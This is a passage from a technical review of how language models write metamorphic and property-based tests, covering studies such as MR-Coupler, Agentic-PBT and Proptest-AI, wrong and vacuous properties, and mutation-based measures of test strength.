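Early language models proposed far more invalid relations than the students did. Luu, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?*, asked ChatGPT for relations for nine systems. According to Zheng and colleagues, some were correct, even for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but a large portion were vague, unjustifiable or incorrect. A larger study, *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?* (2025), covered 37 systems and found 29.9% of GPT-3.5's proposals and 43.8% of GPT-4's valid. Most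 of GPT-4's valid relations were new, with 38.6% of all its proposals being valid relations that earlier studies of those systems hadn't identified.

People can also find a wrong relation plausible. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, suggest that when the destination in a navigation app moves closer to the start, the path should get shorter. This can fail if the new destination is across a river, where it is closer in a straight line but farther by road.

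Zheng and colleagues warn of a "validity bottleneck", in which the work of checking proposed relations may partly replace the work of finding them. They recommend that experts review the proposals, that testers check them against specifications and existing tests, and that several models criticise them independently. One method in their survey had a model check its own proposals and revise them with expert feedback. For a program used in the safety design of nuclear or similar heat-and-flow systems, the method recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more.

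Another approach gives the model a more specific question. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a function in a Java class and looks for others in that class that are likely to be related to it. These may have similar names and data types, call the same code, or read and write the same stored values. On average this narrowed about 30 candidates to seven. The language model then writes a test relating the original function to one of these. An encryption function might be paired with a decryption function, for example, and a test that encrypts a value and then decrypts it can expose an encryption function that ignores the key it receives and uses a default one.

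Xu and colleagues then filter the tests by running each one with extra inputs on both the existing code and mutants of it. They discard a test if it passes less often on the existing code than on the mutants, because a true relation should hold more often on the existing code.

They tried this on 100 functions with four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They counted a test as valid if it ran, related at least two calls and passed on the project's latest version. When they asked the models directly for tests, 41% to 55% were valid, compared with 72% to 85% for the full method. Passing on the latest version doesn't prove that a relation is true, so two people also examined one test for each function. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and could not decide on the other three. All these models are older than the current ones.

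The same study tested the method on 50 real bugs. With the best model, the method exposed 22 of them, compared with 7 for direct prompting. For 19 of the 22, several different relations each exposed the bug, so the method could often miss one relation and still find the bug.

With the same model, the filter reduced false alarms from 9.4% of the runnable tests to 5.5%, but it also reduced the share of tests that exposed a bug from 14.1% to 7.8%, and the number of bugs found from 24 to 22. The filter treats the existing code as correct. If that code has a bug, a good test can fail just as a wrong test does, and the filter may discard both. This is a larger problem when a model has just written the code and nobody has used it yet.

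### Relations with a proof

For some kinds of program, existing mathematics provides relations that need no such filter. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies language models that turn a written planning problem into an optimization model, which consists of unknown quantities, a total to minimise or maximise, and limits on those quantities. A program called a solver then finds the best plan.

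Suppose a firm must move at least 200 crates as cheaply as possible. A van trip carries 10 crates and costs $30, and a truck trip carries 40 crates and costs $100. The best plan is five truck trips, for $500. Each number in the problem has a role, such as a requirement or a cost, and the role determines how the best total may respond when the number changes. Li and Hai derive relations from these roles, four of which apply here:

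- Raising the required number of crates can't lower the cost, because any plan that moves 210 crates also moves 200.
- With no crates to move, the cost must be zero.
- If the price of a truck trip rises far enough, the cost must equal the cost with trucks banned, which is $600.
- Exchanging all the van's numbers with the truck's must leave the cost unchanged, since only the names have moved.

If the language model makes a unit error and multiplies the truck's price by ten, the solver chooses 20 van trips, for $600. The first three relations still hold, but the exchange exposes the error, because after the swap a van trip carries 40 crates for $100 and the total cost falls to $500.

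If the model multiplies both prices by ten, the cost is $5,000 before and after the exchange, and every relation holds. Li and Hai prove that a test cannot detect multiplication of the whole total by a positive constant if its verdict doesn't depend on the scale of the results. This applies to all of their tests. The doubling program passed the shortest-path relations for the same reason. Li and Hai call the tenfold error harmless because the best plan is still five truck trips, although the firm would see a cost ten times too high.

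Their second undetectable error is an extra limit that never affects a tested input, such as "at most 1,000 truck trips". Only a test with many more crates could reveal it. A third result concerns a model that consistently multiplies one number, such as the truck's price, by the wrong factor. When the tests must rely on the generated model to decide which relations apply, changing one number at a time generally can't expose this error. Only exchanging two items with matching roles can, and many problems have no such pair.

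Li and Hai then tested 326 correct models and 6,947 copies with one deliberate error each. Their relations flagged none of the correct models, while an earlier method flagged 54.9% of them. The earlier method cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the best total changes by less than 5%, but a correct model's total may not change at all if another limit is tighter.

The relations missed many errors. The table shows the share they detected when the tests could use a trusted formulation of the problem and when they couldn't.

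| Error in the optimization model | With a trusted formulation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| One limit points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| One cost or profit is missing from the total | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| One limit is missing | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number is ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| The whole total is doubled | 0% | 0% |
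| A limit is added that never matters | 0% | 0% |

A missing limit is hard to detect because changing its value has no effect, so a check that the cost doesn't fall still passes. A trusted formulation can help by showing that a change must make the problem impossible. If the model being tested still finds a plan after that change, something is missing from it.

Relations can also catch errors that a test against a correct expected output misses. Of the 5,545 faulty models with errors of a kind the tests could in principle detect, 1,321 gave the right total for the original numbers. An example-based test using those numbers would have passed all 1,321, but checking the relations exposed 40.4% of them.

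The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the roles are correct. In practice, a language model must read them from the problem text. When a 7-billion-parameter model did so, the relations flagged 155 of the 562 optimization models whose totals matched the published answers. A review of the flags found real defects in 23.2% of the models and traced the remaining flags to misread roles, such as a rate per trip labelled as a requirement.

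Li and Hai reduced the 155 flags to 13 by skipping a test when the assigned role conflicted with how the optimization model used the number. This also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%. Their proofs show that each relation follows from its role, but a person or program still has to identify the role correctly.

### Rewording the prompt

Wang and Zhu apply metamorphic testing to the language model that writes the code. Their method, metamorphic prompt testing, uses a single relation, which is that prompts with the same meaning should produce programs that behave the same way. For the shortest-path task, a tester might ask the model once for "the length of the shortest path" and once for "the least total weight of any route", then run both resulting programs on the same network, whereas an ordinary metamorphic test would run one program on two inputs.

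The two methods also support different conclusions. A program that violates a true relation on its inputs is faulty, but when two programs disagree, either may be at fault, or the rewording may have changed the task. Prompt testing is closer to writing a program twice and comparing the versions, except that the same model writes both and may repeat its mistakes.

Wang and Zhu tried the method with GPT-4 on the 164 HumanEval problems. The model wrote a program for each problem, reworded the description and wrote another program from each rewording. The rewordings left the function's opening line and any sample inputs and outputs unchanged. A tool then generated up to 20 inputs, and the method flagged the original program if more than half of the other programs gave a different output from it on at least one input.

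GPT-4 wrote 24 faulty programs and 140 correct ones. With five prompts, the method flagged 18 of the faulty programs (75%) and raised false alarms on 12 of the correct ones (8.6%). Among the other settings, those that detect more faulty programs also raise more false alarms.

| Setting | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three prompts | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Five prompts | 75.0% | 8.6% |
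| Seven prompts | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| Same prompt repeated five times, no rewording | 58.3% | 7.1% |
| Flag on any disagreement | 83.3% | 22.1% |

The gap between 58.3% and 75% is only four of the 24 faulty programs. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the reasons for the failures are still relevant. Most of the misses occurred because the rewordings barely differed from the original wording. In one problem, which asks how many *n*-digit numbers start or end with 1, the rewordings did little more than replace "total quantity" with "total amount" or "total number". The new programs then made the same mistake as the original program, so there was no disagreement to detect.

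The false alarms came mainly from rewordings that were more like one another than like the original. One occurred on the ambiguous duplicates problem from the previous section. The rewordings asked for a function to "eliminate any duplicate integers", which suggests keeping one copy of each. The problem's author did not intend that reading, but the programs written from the rewordings outvoted a correct program.

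## Wrong properties and false alarms

A wrong property is one that some correct program fails. Let S(*x*, *y*) again mean that *y* is a correct output for the valid input *x*. An invariant P is wrong if S(*x*, *y*) is true but P(*x*, *y*) is false for some *x* and *y*. A generator that draws invalid inputs can also make a correct program fail, because the program was never required to handle them. Both kinds of failure are false alarms, and someone has to work out that the fault lies in the test.

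### How a property comes to be wrong

Some properties are wrong because they require more than the documentation guarantees. NumPy's `cumsum` function returns running totals, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 3, 6]. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux, 2023) includes a model-written test that requires the output of `cumsum` to have the same shape as the input. The documentation guarantees this only for one-dimensional arrays, or when the caller chooses an axis to sum along. Given a two-dimensional array and no axis, `cumsum` correctly returns a one-dimensional array, and the test fails.

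A wrong property can look like common knowledge. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that tested `easter()`, a function in the date library python-dateutil, by checking that Easter fell on a Sunday. For the year 2480, the function's Julian option returned 19 April, which is a Friday in the modern calendar that Python uses. But the function had returned a date in the old Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind by then, so the modern date is 5 May, a Sunday. The agent's test also required Easter to fall in March or April, which is wrong for Orthodox Easter. When the researchers reported the failure, the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, though they agreed that it was confusing.

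The same agent tested `LookupDict`, a class in the web library requests, for the usual behaviour of a Python dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that the class wasn't meant to work like one. The agent's guess was reasonable, since the class has "dict" in its name and builds on Python's dictionary type.

A property can also be true for only some of the inputs the generator draws. In a network of two-way links with no cycles, there are always fewer links than vertices. GPT-4 used this rule to test a cycle-finding function, but its generator could also produce one-way links. If A links to B and C, and B links to C, no route leads back to its start, yet there are three links and three vertices. A function that correctly reports no cycle in this network fails the test.

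For compilers, the boundary between valid and invalid inputs is especially strict. Clang, a compiler for C and C++, has a built-in operation that rounds a memory address down to a multiple of a given number. According to its manual, the result is undefined if that number isn't a power of two when the program runs, so any result is acceptable in that case. Naziri and colleagues show a model-written test that generates only powers of two. The test compares the result computed during compilation with the result computed when the program runs, and it found a case where the two computations read different bytes from memory. It also discards any program that doesn't compile, which prevents false alarms from invalid programs but means the test can't detect a compiler that wrongly rejects a valid one.

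Floating-point arithmetic breaks properties that are true in ordinary mathematics. The last running total of a list should equal the list's sum, but computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Adding ten copies of 0.1 from left to right gives 0.9999999999999999, while adding them in pairs gives exactly 1. According to NumPy's documentation, `cumsum` and `sum` can differ for this reason. The usual remedy is to accept a small difference, as the instructions for the agent that tested `easter()` recommend.

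Wrong properties are harder to notice when the exceptions are rare. The international standard for numbering weeks sometimes puts the last days of December in the following year and the first days of January in the previous year. For example, 1 January 2021 was in week 53 of 2020. A test that GPT-4 wrote for Python's date functions allowed for the December case but not the January one. About one date in 425 is a January exception, so a test that drew 100 dates uniformly at random would miss them all nearly four times in five. It could pass for weeks and then raise a false alarm.

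A wrong property can still expose a real bug. The agent tested a function that computes a hash, a short code that stands for a piece of data, and required different lists to have different hashes. The test exposed a mistake in how the function sorted a list's contents, which gave every list the same hash. But the function was meant to ignore order, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] still have the same hash after the proposed repair, and the agent's test would fail on them. Whether a failure is a false alarm therefore depends on the input as well as the property.

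### Compared with wrong expected outputs

An example-based test can be faulty because its input is invalid or its expected output is wrong. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write such tests and traced the cause of each faulty one by hand. On the six benchmarks for which they report the full split, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. The model was small and is now old, but most of these faults were of the kind a property can avoid, since it doesn't need an expected output for each input.

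A property doesn't need an exact expected output, so it avoids the more common error, a wrong expected output. Invalid inputs become more likely, because an example needs only one valid input but a generator must produce valid inputs every time. Properties also introduce a new error, a rule that is right for most inputs but wrong for a few.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could find bugs planted in Python libraries, using example-based tests in some attempts and property-based tests in others. The researchers classified 20 failed attempts for each model and kind of test. Of the example-based failures, 59% were due to a wrong expected value. Of the property-based failures, 62% occurred because the generated inputs never reached the bug, so wrong properties accounted for at most 38%.

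These are shares of the failed attempts, so they don't show how often each kind of test is wrong. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds, written by one model for the same 16 problems, but only after removing wrong properties and wrong expected outputs. The evidence supports the expectation that properties reduce wrong answers in tests, but it doesn't show by how much.

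### Proptest-AI

Vikram and colleagues were the first to systematically measure model-written property-based tests. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries. Their tool, Proptest-AI, worked best with two prompts, one to list up to five properties of a function's output and one to write a test of each.

Vikram and colleagues ran every test 1,000 times on the real library. A test was "valid" if it never stopped with an error other than a failed assertion, and "sound" if no assertion failed. Barr and colleagues, whose definitions appear in the first section, would call a property that accepts every correct output "complete", not "sound". This measure of soundness assumes the library is correct, so a test that exposed a real bug would count as unsound. Vikram and colleagues considered a mistake by the model more likely than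 a bug in the library.

To check that assumption, raters read the documentation and judged 219 assertions by hand. They found 173 (79%) to be true. Their verdicts on whole tests matched the results of the 1,000 runs except for one test, which contained a wrong assertion that the runs had never triggered.

In the best setting, GPT-4 with two prompts, 41.74% of the 733 tests were both valid and sound, meaning that they ran without errors and no assertion failed. Most of the others failed because of errors rather than wrong properties. An error stopped 333 tests at least once, for example because the generator drew a length of time too large for Python to represent. Only 94 tests ran without such errors but failed an assertion, and on average they still passed a little under half of their runs.

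Proptest-AI doesn't run the tests it writes, so the model couldn't use the results to correct these errors. The models are also far out of date, so the 41.74% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### Agentic-PBT

Unlike in Proptest-AI, the model in Agentic-PBT runs and revises its tests. The agent is instructed to test only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The agent also reads a function's callers to learn which inputs the function should handle. When a test fails, the agent is instructed to check whether the failure repeats, whether a real user could supply that input, and whether the documentation, comments or usage really support the property. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent rewrites the test. Otherwise it writes a bug report.

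Maaz and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules of 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. The researchers had the model score the reports, dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, and drew 50 of the rest at random. Two of the researchers judged each report and, after discussion, accepted 28 of the 50 (56%) as real bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They would have sent only 16 to the maintainers, because some of the real bugs were too minor to report.

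Before the discussion, the two reviewers had often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither knew all of these packages well, and a function's intended behaviour is often clear only to its maintainers. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude from the Easter case that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only the maintainers can decide which property is right.

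### Ten programs in five domains

Python libraries are fairly easy to test, because a test can call a function directly and examine what it returns. In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tried both writers on harder targets. They chose two programs from each of five domains:

- the deep learning libraries JAX and PyTorch
- the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB
- the system programs OpenSSH, for remote login, and cronie, for scheduling jobs
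- the compilers GCC and Clang
- vLLM and SGLang, which run language models for many users at once

Databases, compilers and system programs take text in their own languages as input, such as a database query or a C program. The researchers supplied short pieces of code that run each program on an input and return its output. The language model had to write the generators and properties.

For each program, the researchers picked 30 documented features at random, such as one database function or one compiler option, and had Agentic-PBT and Proptest-AI write tests for them using Claude Opus 5. Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352 tests and Proptest-AI wrote 6,853. The researchers ran each tool's tests for 30 minutes per program on 20 processor cores, restarting them with new random inputs, and counted failures of the same test with matching error messages as one.

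Agentic-PBT's tests produced 627 distinct failures and Proptest-AI's produced 1,298. Two researchers independently judged 30 failures from each. They counted a failure as real if the program violated its documentation, had a security defect, or behaved differently from another program where the two were supposed to match. They counted it as a false alarm if the test required behaviour that the documentation doesn't specify. Their agreement was 0.69 on the same scale as before, much higher than in the earlier study.

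| Writer | Distinct failures | Real in the sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-PBT | 627 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16.7% to 47.9% |
| Proptest-AI | 1,298 | 4 of 30 (13%) | 5.3% to 29.7% |

The intervals overlap, so the samples are too small to establish that Agentic-PBT's failures are more often real. Applying the two rates to all the failures gives about 190 real failures for Agentic-PBT and 170 for Proptest-AI. If those estimates are roughly right, the two found similar numbers of real failures, but someone reading every failure would have had to dismiss about 1,130 false alarms from Proptest-AI and about 440 from Agentic-PBT.

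The 30% and the earlier study's 56% measure different things, so the lower figure does not by itself show a decline. The 56% covers only reports that the agent judged worth writing and that then passed a ranking, while the 30% covers every failure of the finished tests, including those that appeared only after the agent had stopped work.

### Where the properties come from

The shares of invariants and round trips given earlier come from a fuller classification by Naziri and colleagues, who weighted their 500 sampled tests to represent all the tests that Agentic-PBT wrote with Opus 5.

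| What the main check does | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Checks an invariant of one output | 47.5% |
| Relates the outputs of two runs | 21.3% |
| Compares the output with another implementation | 19.3% |
| Checks that the program rejects an invalid input | 6.1% |
| Checks a round trip | 3.5% |
| Checks only that the program doesn't crash | 1.5% |
| Checks a value given in the documentation | 0.8% |

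The mix of tests depends on the domain. Deep learning libraries overlap with NumPy, so 27% of their tests compare results with NumPy or another implementation. The manuals for system programs often describe two ways of writing the same thing. In cronie's schedule files, for example, a test can check that a line starting with `@weekly` produces the same schedule as one starting with `0 0 * * 0`.

For 78% of the tests, the property appears in the program's documentation, either in a manual or in descriptions written inside the code. For another 14%, the clearest source is the code itself. Properties come from code more often in the language-serving programs than in the rest, at 38%, compared with 56% from documentation. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the sources, and a second model that checked 100 of the tests agreed with the first on the type of source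 for 75%.

Most of the sampled failures were false alarms, even though most properties come from the documentation, partly because the failures aren't a random selection of the tests. In a program with few bugs, most true properties pass, so wrong ones make up a large share of the failures. A model can also base a property on a sentence in the manual but leave out a condition attached to it, as in the `cumsum` test, or test the property on an input that the sentence doesn't cover.

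### From raw failures to accepted reports

In a separate, larger search of 742 features, Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs to the programs' maintainers. The maintainers rejected only three. They confirmed 109, of which 65 were new and 44 had also been reported by other people. The other 68 were still awaiting a decision.

The raw failures went through several rounds of triage to separate real bugs from false alarms before they became these reports. The agent first revised tests whose failures it considered false alarms. The researchers then ran the finished tests for an hour per feature, and another language-model agent discarded the failures it judged false and merged the rest into distinct candidate bugs. Before the maintainers saw a candidate, a researcher read it, reproduced it on the newest version of the program and wrote a short program that demonstrated it.

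The 30% describes failures before the second agent and the researchers examined them, while the rejection rate of under 2% describes those that remained. The low rejection rate is therefore mainly evidence that the triage worked, and only weak evidence of how often the model writes a wrong property. It would rise to 39% (71 of 180) if the maintainers rejected every pending report, though the decisions so far make that unlikely.

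This process found a confirmed bug in ArangoDB's `SUBSTITUTE` function, which replaces one piece of text with another wherever it occurs. The test compared the function's results with those of Python's replacement function. For an empty string, ArangoDB returned a null value and a warning instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the next day. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results of this kind, which a tester watching only for crashes would have missed.

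Triage may also throw away real bugs. The researchers didn't review the failures that the second agent discarded, so nobody knows how many were real bugs. The first agent can also find a bug but write a final test that misses it. While testing a PyTorch function, it reported a failure for one kind of call, but its final test no longer generated such calls.

In their Python study, Maaz and colleagues ranked all the reports again using a scoring guide based on the first 50 reviews. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were real bugs. In later work, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to examine the most serious candidates, at about an hour per bug, and dropped any candidate that one of the three doubted. This much checking is reasonable before asking volunteers to investigate a bug, but it would be expensive for every test failure.

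Reading a property without running it is a much weaker check. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions and model-written assertions about their results. The programmers could assume each function was correct and had to judge whether the assertion was too. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both kinds. Explanations in English didn't improve their judgement overall.

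One of the incorrect assertions tested a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion expected [1, 1] because it built its own list of common elements without removing repeats. The mistake is hard to see in the code but becomes obvious when someone tries that input. A failing property-based test supplies such an input, usually a small one, so the reviewer can check whether the program's answer is right in that case instead of judging the rule in general.

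*PropGen* (2026) reports a similar result for Android apps. Its method has GPT-5.2 explore an app, write down what each feature should do, and turn this into properties, each with a condition for when it applies. Two experienced developers judged 912 of 985 properties (92.6%) to be valid. But when the researchers ran the properties for six hours per app, 127 raised false alarms. The developers had rejected only 73 properties, so they must have judged at least 54 of those 127 to be valid.

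The model then repaired 118 of the 127, using the failing run to work out what was wrong. For 53 of these it changed the precondition, usually because the property applied on screens where it shouldn't have. For 64 it changed the expected result, which had been too specific, and for one it changed the sequence of taps. The properties also found 25 new bugs in the apps. The repair began only after people had confirmed that each failure was a false alarm. Without that step, a model could change a correct property until a buggy app passed it.

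### Mature programs and new code

Agentic-PBT, Proptest-AI and *PropGen* all tested established software. Developers had used and corrected these programs for years, so most of the easy bugs were gone. Having fewer bugs to find lowers the share of failures that are real, even if the properties are equally good.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 properties, of which 100 are wrong and always fail. If 45 of the 900 true properties expose a bug in a mature program, 31% of the 145 failures are real. If 450 of them expose a bug in a new program, 82% of the 550 failures are real. These numbers are invented, but they show why the 13% and 30% found by Naziri and colleagues can't be applied to code that a model has just written.

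New code also has a disadvantage, because there is less evidence of what it should do. Most of Agentic-PBT's properties came from documentation that people had written and corrected over time, and the agent could look at existing callers to see which inputs were normal. A new function may have only a short task description and a few sample inputs and outputs. He and colleagues discard properties that contradict such samples, but a wrong property can agree with every sample and fail on other inputs.

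With new code, it is also harder to tell whether the test or the code is wrong. The assumption Vikram and colleagues made is sensible for a mature library, where a failed assertion is more likely to come from the model's mistake than from a bug in the library. That assumption isn't justified for new code, which also has no maintainers to ask.

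## Weak properties, vacuous properties and inputs that miss the bug

A test misses a fault either because the property accepts the faulty output or because the generator never draws an input that exposes the fault. The test then passes, so nobody has a reason to look at it again, whereas a wrong property produces a failure that somebody can investigate.

A property accepts a program if the program satisfies it on every valid input. A true property accepts every correct program, and it is weak if it also accepts many incorrect ones. Property P is stronger than property Q if the programs P accepts are a proper subset of those Q accepts. For example, "the output is a rearrangement of the input" is stronger than "the output is as long as the input", because every rearrangement has the right length. Many pairs of properties can't be ranked this way. For instance, "the output is in order" and "the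 output has the right length" each accept programs that the other rejects.

To pass a test of two properties, a program must pass the test of each, so adding a true property never makes a test weaker. A complete property accepts only correct programs, and a vacuous one accepts every program.

### Five faulty sorting functions

The table applies four true properties of a sorting function to five faulty versions. As before, "fails" means that some input exposes the fault.

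| What the faulty function does | Output is in order | Length is kept | Sorting twice changes nothing | Shuffling the input changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Returns the input unchanged | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Drops duplicates | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Sorts in descending order | fails | passes | passes | passes |
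| Leaves lists longer than ten unsorted | fails | passes | passes | fails |

Checking that a second sort leaves the result unchanged catches none of the five. The property, *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), only requires the function to leave its own output alone, and many functions that don't sort satisfy it. It isn't vacuous, because a sort that makes a single pass through the list, swapping neighbours that are out of order, fails it by turning [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3] and then into [1, 2, 3].

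The first two properties together catch all five faults, but they are not complete. A function that replaces every number with 0 returns an ordered list of the right length and also passes the other two properties. Checking that the output is a rearrangement of the input would expose it.

### Measuring strength with mutants

Nobody can list every program in A(P), so testers estimate a property's strength from a sample of faulty programs, usually mutants of a correct one. The mutation score of a test is

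mutants that fail the test / mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator leaves out mutants whose change doesn't affect the output. In a function that sorts whole numbers, for example, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" may only swap equal numbers, so no test of the output could detect the change. Finding these mutants can take a lot of work, even in a small program.

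If the five faulty sorts are used as mutants, the ordering property scores 60%, the length and shuffling properties score 40% each, and the sorting-twice property scores 0%. Order and length together score 100%, but the function that returns only zeros would still pass both. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the properties catch faults the mutants don't represent.

*FitSpec*, by Braquehais and Runciman, presents a tool that tests mutants of Haskell functions and shows the user the simplest one that passes every property. Its README, copied on ecosyste.ms, gives five properties for a sorting function, including that the output is ordered, has the same length as the input and contains the same elements. Only three of 4,000 mutants passed. The simplest turned [0, 0, 1] into [0, 1, 1] and sorted every other list correctly. Both lists contain the values 0 and 1, so none of the five properties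 detects that a 0 has become a 1. A programmer who sees this mutant knows to add a check that each value occurs equally often in the input and the output, whereas the score of 99.9% alone would have suggested that the properties were good enough.

The tool also identifies properties that contribute nothing. In the sorting example, three of the five properties rejected as many mutants as all five.

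Vikram and colleagues made their mutants by altering a function's output instead of its code. A mutant has the form *f′*(*x*) = mut(*f*(*x*)), where a language model writes mut to break one documented property. For NumPy's `cumsum`, one mutant reversed the list of running totals to break the rule that they never decrease. (The rule is itself wrong, since a negative number lowers the total, but reversing the list is still a fault that a test should catch.)

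They tried these mutants only on tests that had run without errors and passed on the real library. These tests caught 44% to 80% of the mutants, depending on the model and prompt. Vikram and colleagues then calculated the share of 200 documented properties for which at least one of these tests caught a mutant of that property. The highest share was 20.5%, for GPT-4 with two prompts. With a single prompt, GPT-4 had the highest mutation score (the percentage of mutants caught), 79.8%, but covered only 7% of the properties because few of its tests qualified. The mutation score leaves out unusable tests, so it can be high even when there are many of them. The models are old, but the same calculation would be useful for newer ones.

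### Checks that accept almost anything

In the table below, `xs` is the list that the generator drew and `ys` is the output of `my_sort`.

| Kind of check | Example | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | `assert len(ys) >= 0` | No list has a negative length |
| Comparing the function with itself | `assert my_sort(xs) == my_sort(xs)` | Both sides contain the same mistake |
| Precondition that no input meets | `if len(set(xs)) > len(xs): assert ys == sorted(xs)` | No list has more distinct values than elements |
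| Swallowed exception | `with suppress(Exception): assert ys == sorted(xs)` | A failed assertion is an exception, and `suppress` discards it |
| Type-only check | `assert isinstance(ys, list)` | Any list will do |

In the third example, the programmer wanted to test lists with repeated values and should have written `<`. The assertion is complete but never runs.

Two of these checks can still catch some bugs. Comparing a function with itself catches output that varies from run to run, and a type check catches a function that returns nothing. In the study by Endres and colleagues described earlier, postconditions that checked only the type rejected 27% of the faulty programs. A crash in `my_sort` would also make most of these tests fail.

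Self-comparison is harder to notice when it is indirect. In one test of a calendar library, a model checked a value by reading the saved calendar with the same faulty parser that had produced the value.

A reasonable-looking test can also hide exceptions. The week-number test in the previous section, which GPT-4 wrote, draws a year, a month and a day at random. It ignores any `ValueError`, which is a sensible way to skip dates that don't exist, such as 31 April. But it also ignores a `ValueError` from the function under test, so it would pass even if that function wrongly raised one for a real date.

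### Detecting vacuous checks

Engineers who verify hardware met this problem in model checking, where a tool examines every state a design can reach to decide whether a specification always holds. For example, a design that never issues a request satisfies the specification "every request receives an acknowledgement". In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

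The usual remedy is to change part of the specification and check it again. If the engineer replaces "receives an acknowledgement" with something impossible and the specification still holds, the design never issues a request. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a specification may cover an optional feature that the design leaves out.

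Certora, which makes verification tools for programs that run on blockchains, uses a simple version of this method. Its *Checking Specifications* explains that the tool adds `assert false` to each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches its assertions, often because the rule has requirements that are harmless separately but can't all hold at once.

The same trick works for property-based tests. Replacing the assertion with `assert False` should make any working test fail. The test with the impossible precondition still passes because Python never reaches the new line, and the test that discards exceptions passes too. Unlike a model checker, which considers every input, a property-based test tries only a sample, so a pass may just mean that inputs that reach the assertion are rare.

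The tautology, the self-comparison and the type check all fail when `assert False` replaces them, so this method doesn't flag them, but running the tests against mutants does. If a test accepts a sort that returns an empty list, one that returns its input and one that sorts in descending order, it probably checks very little. FitSpec's *tutorial property creation* starts with a test that has no properties and catches none of 2,000 mutants, a baseline that any property worth keeping must beat.

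Counting discarded inputs is another way to detect an unmet precondition. In *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020) considers the property that if two search trees (structures that store keys in order) have the same contents, inserting the same key into both keeps their contents the same. Two random trees almost never have the same contents, so QuickCheck discards nearly every pair. Hughes instead generates matching pairs by inserting the same keys in two different orders.

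In Hypothesis, `assume(condition)` discards inputs that don't meet the condition, and the library reports an error if almost no inputs meet it. A test that uses `if` instead doesn't trigger this error, because Hypothesis counts the skipped inputs as passes.

A precondition that discards few inputs can still hide a fault, because those inputs may be exactly the ones that expose it.

### Eight faulty search trees

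Hughes, who wrote QuickCheck with Claessen, compared several kinds of property on one small program. The program stores keys and their values in a binary search tree, where each node has smaller keys on its left and larger keys on its right. It can insert or delete a key, find a key's value and merge two trees.

He made eight faulty versions, three with a bug in insertion, two in deletion and three in merging. One version of insertion throws away the existing tree and keeps only the new key. Another leaves the old value in place when the key already exists. The subtlest bug is in merging, which sometimes keeps the wrong value when both trees contain the same key.

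The simplest properties, which Hughes calls validity properties, require each operation to return a tree whose keys are in the right places. They missed five of the eight bugs. Hughes points out that they would all pass if every operation returned an empty tree.

Three other kinds of property each found all eight bugs:

- Postconditions. After an insertion, for example, looking up the new key must return its value, and all other keys must keep theirs.
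- Metamorphic properties. For example, inserting two different keys in either order must produce the same contents.
- Model-based properties. These convert the tree to a sorted list, perform the same operation on the list, and compare the results.

These kinds differed greatly in how many inputs they needed to find a bug. For each property and each bug it could catch, Hughes found a failure 1,000 times and averaged the number of inputs it took.

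| Kind of property | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | 7.1 inputs | 245 inputs | 77 inputs |
| Metamorphic | 2.4 inputs | 714 inputs | 56 inputs |
| Model-based | 3.1 inputs | 9.8 inputs | 5.8 inputs |

Properties can differ in how quickly they find a bug even when they are logically equivalent. To expose one merging bug, a postcondition needed 50 inputs on average, while an equivalent model-based property needed 8.4. The model-based test compares every key and value in the merged tree, but the postcondition looks up only one random key, so it can run the faulty code many times without failing.

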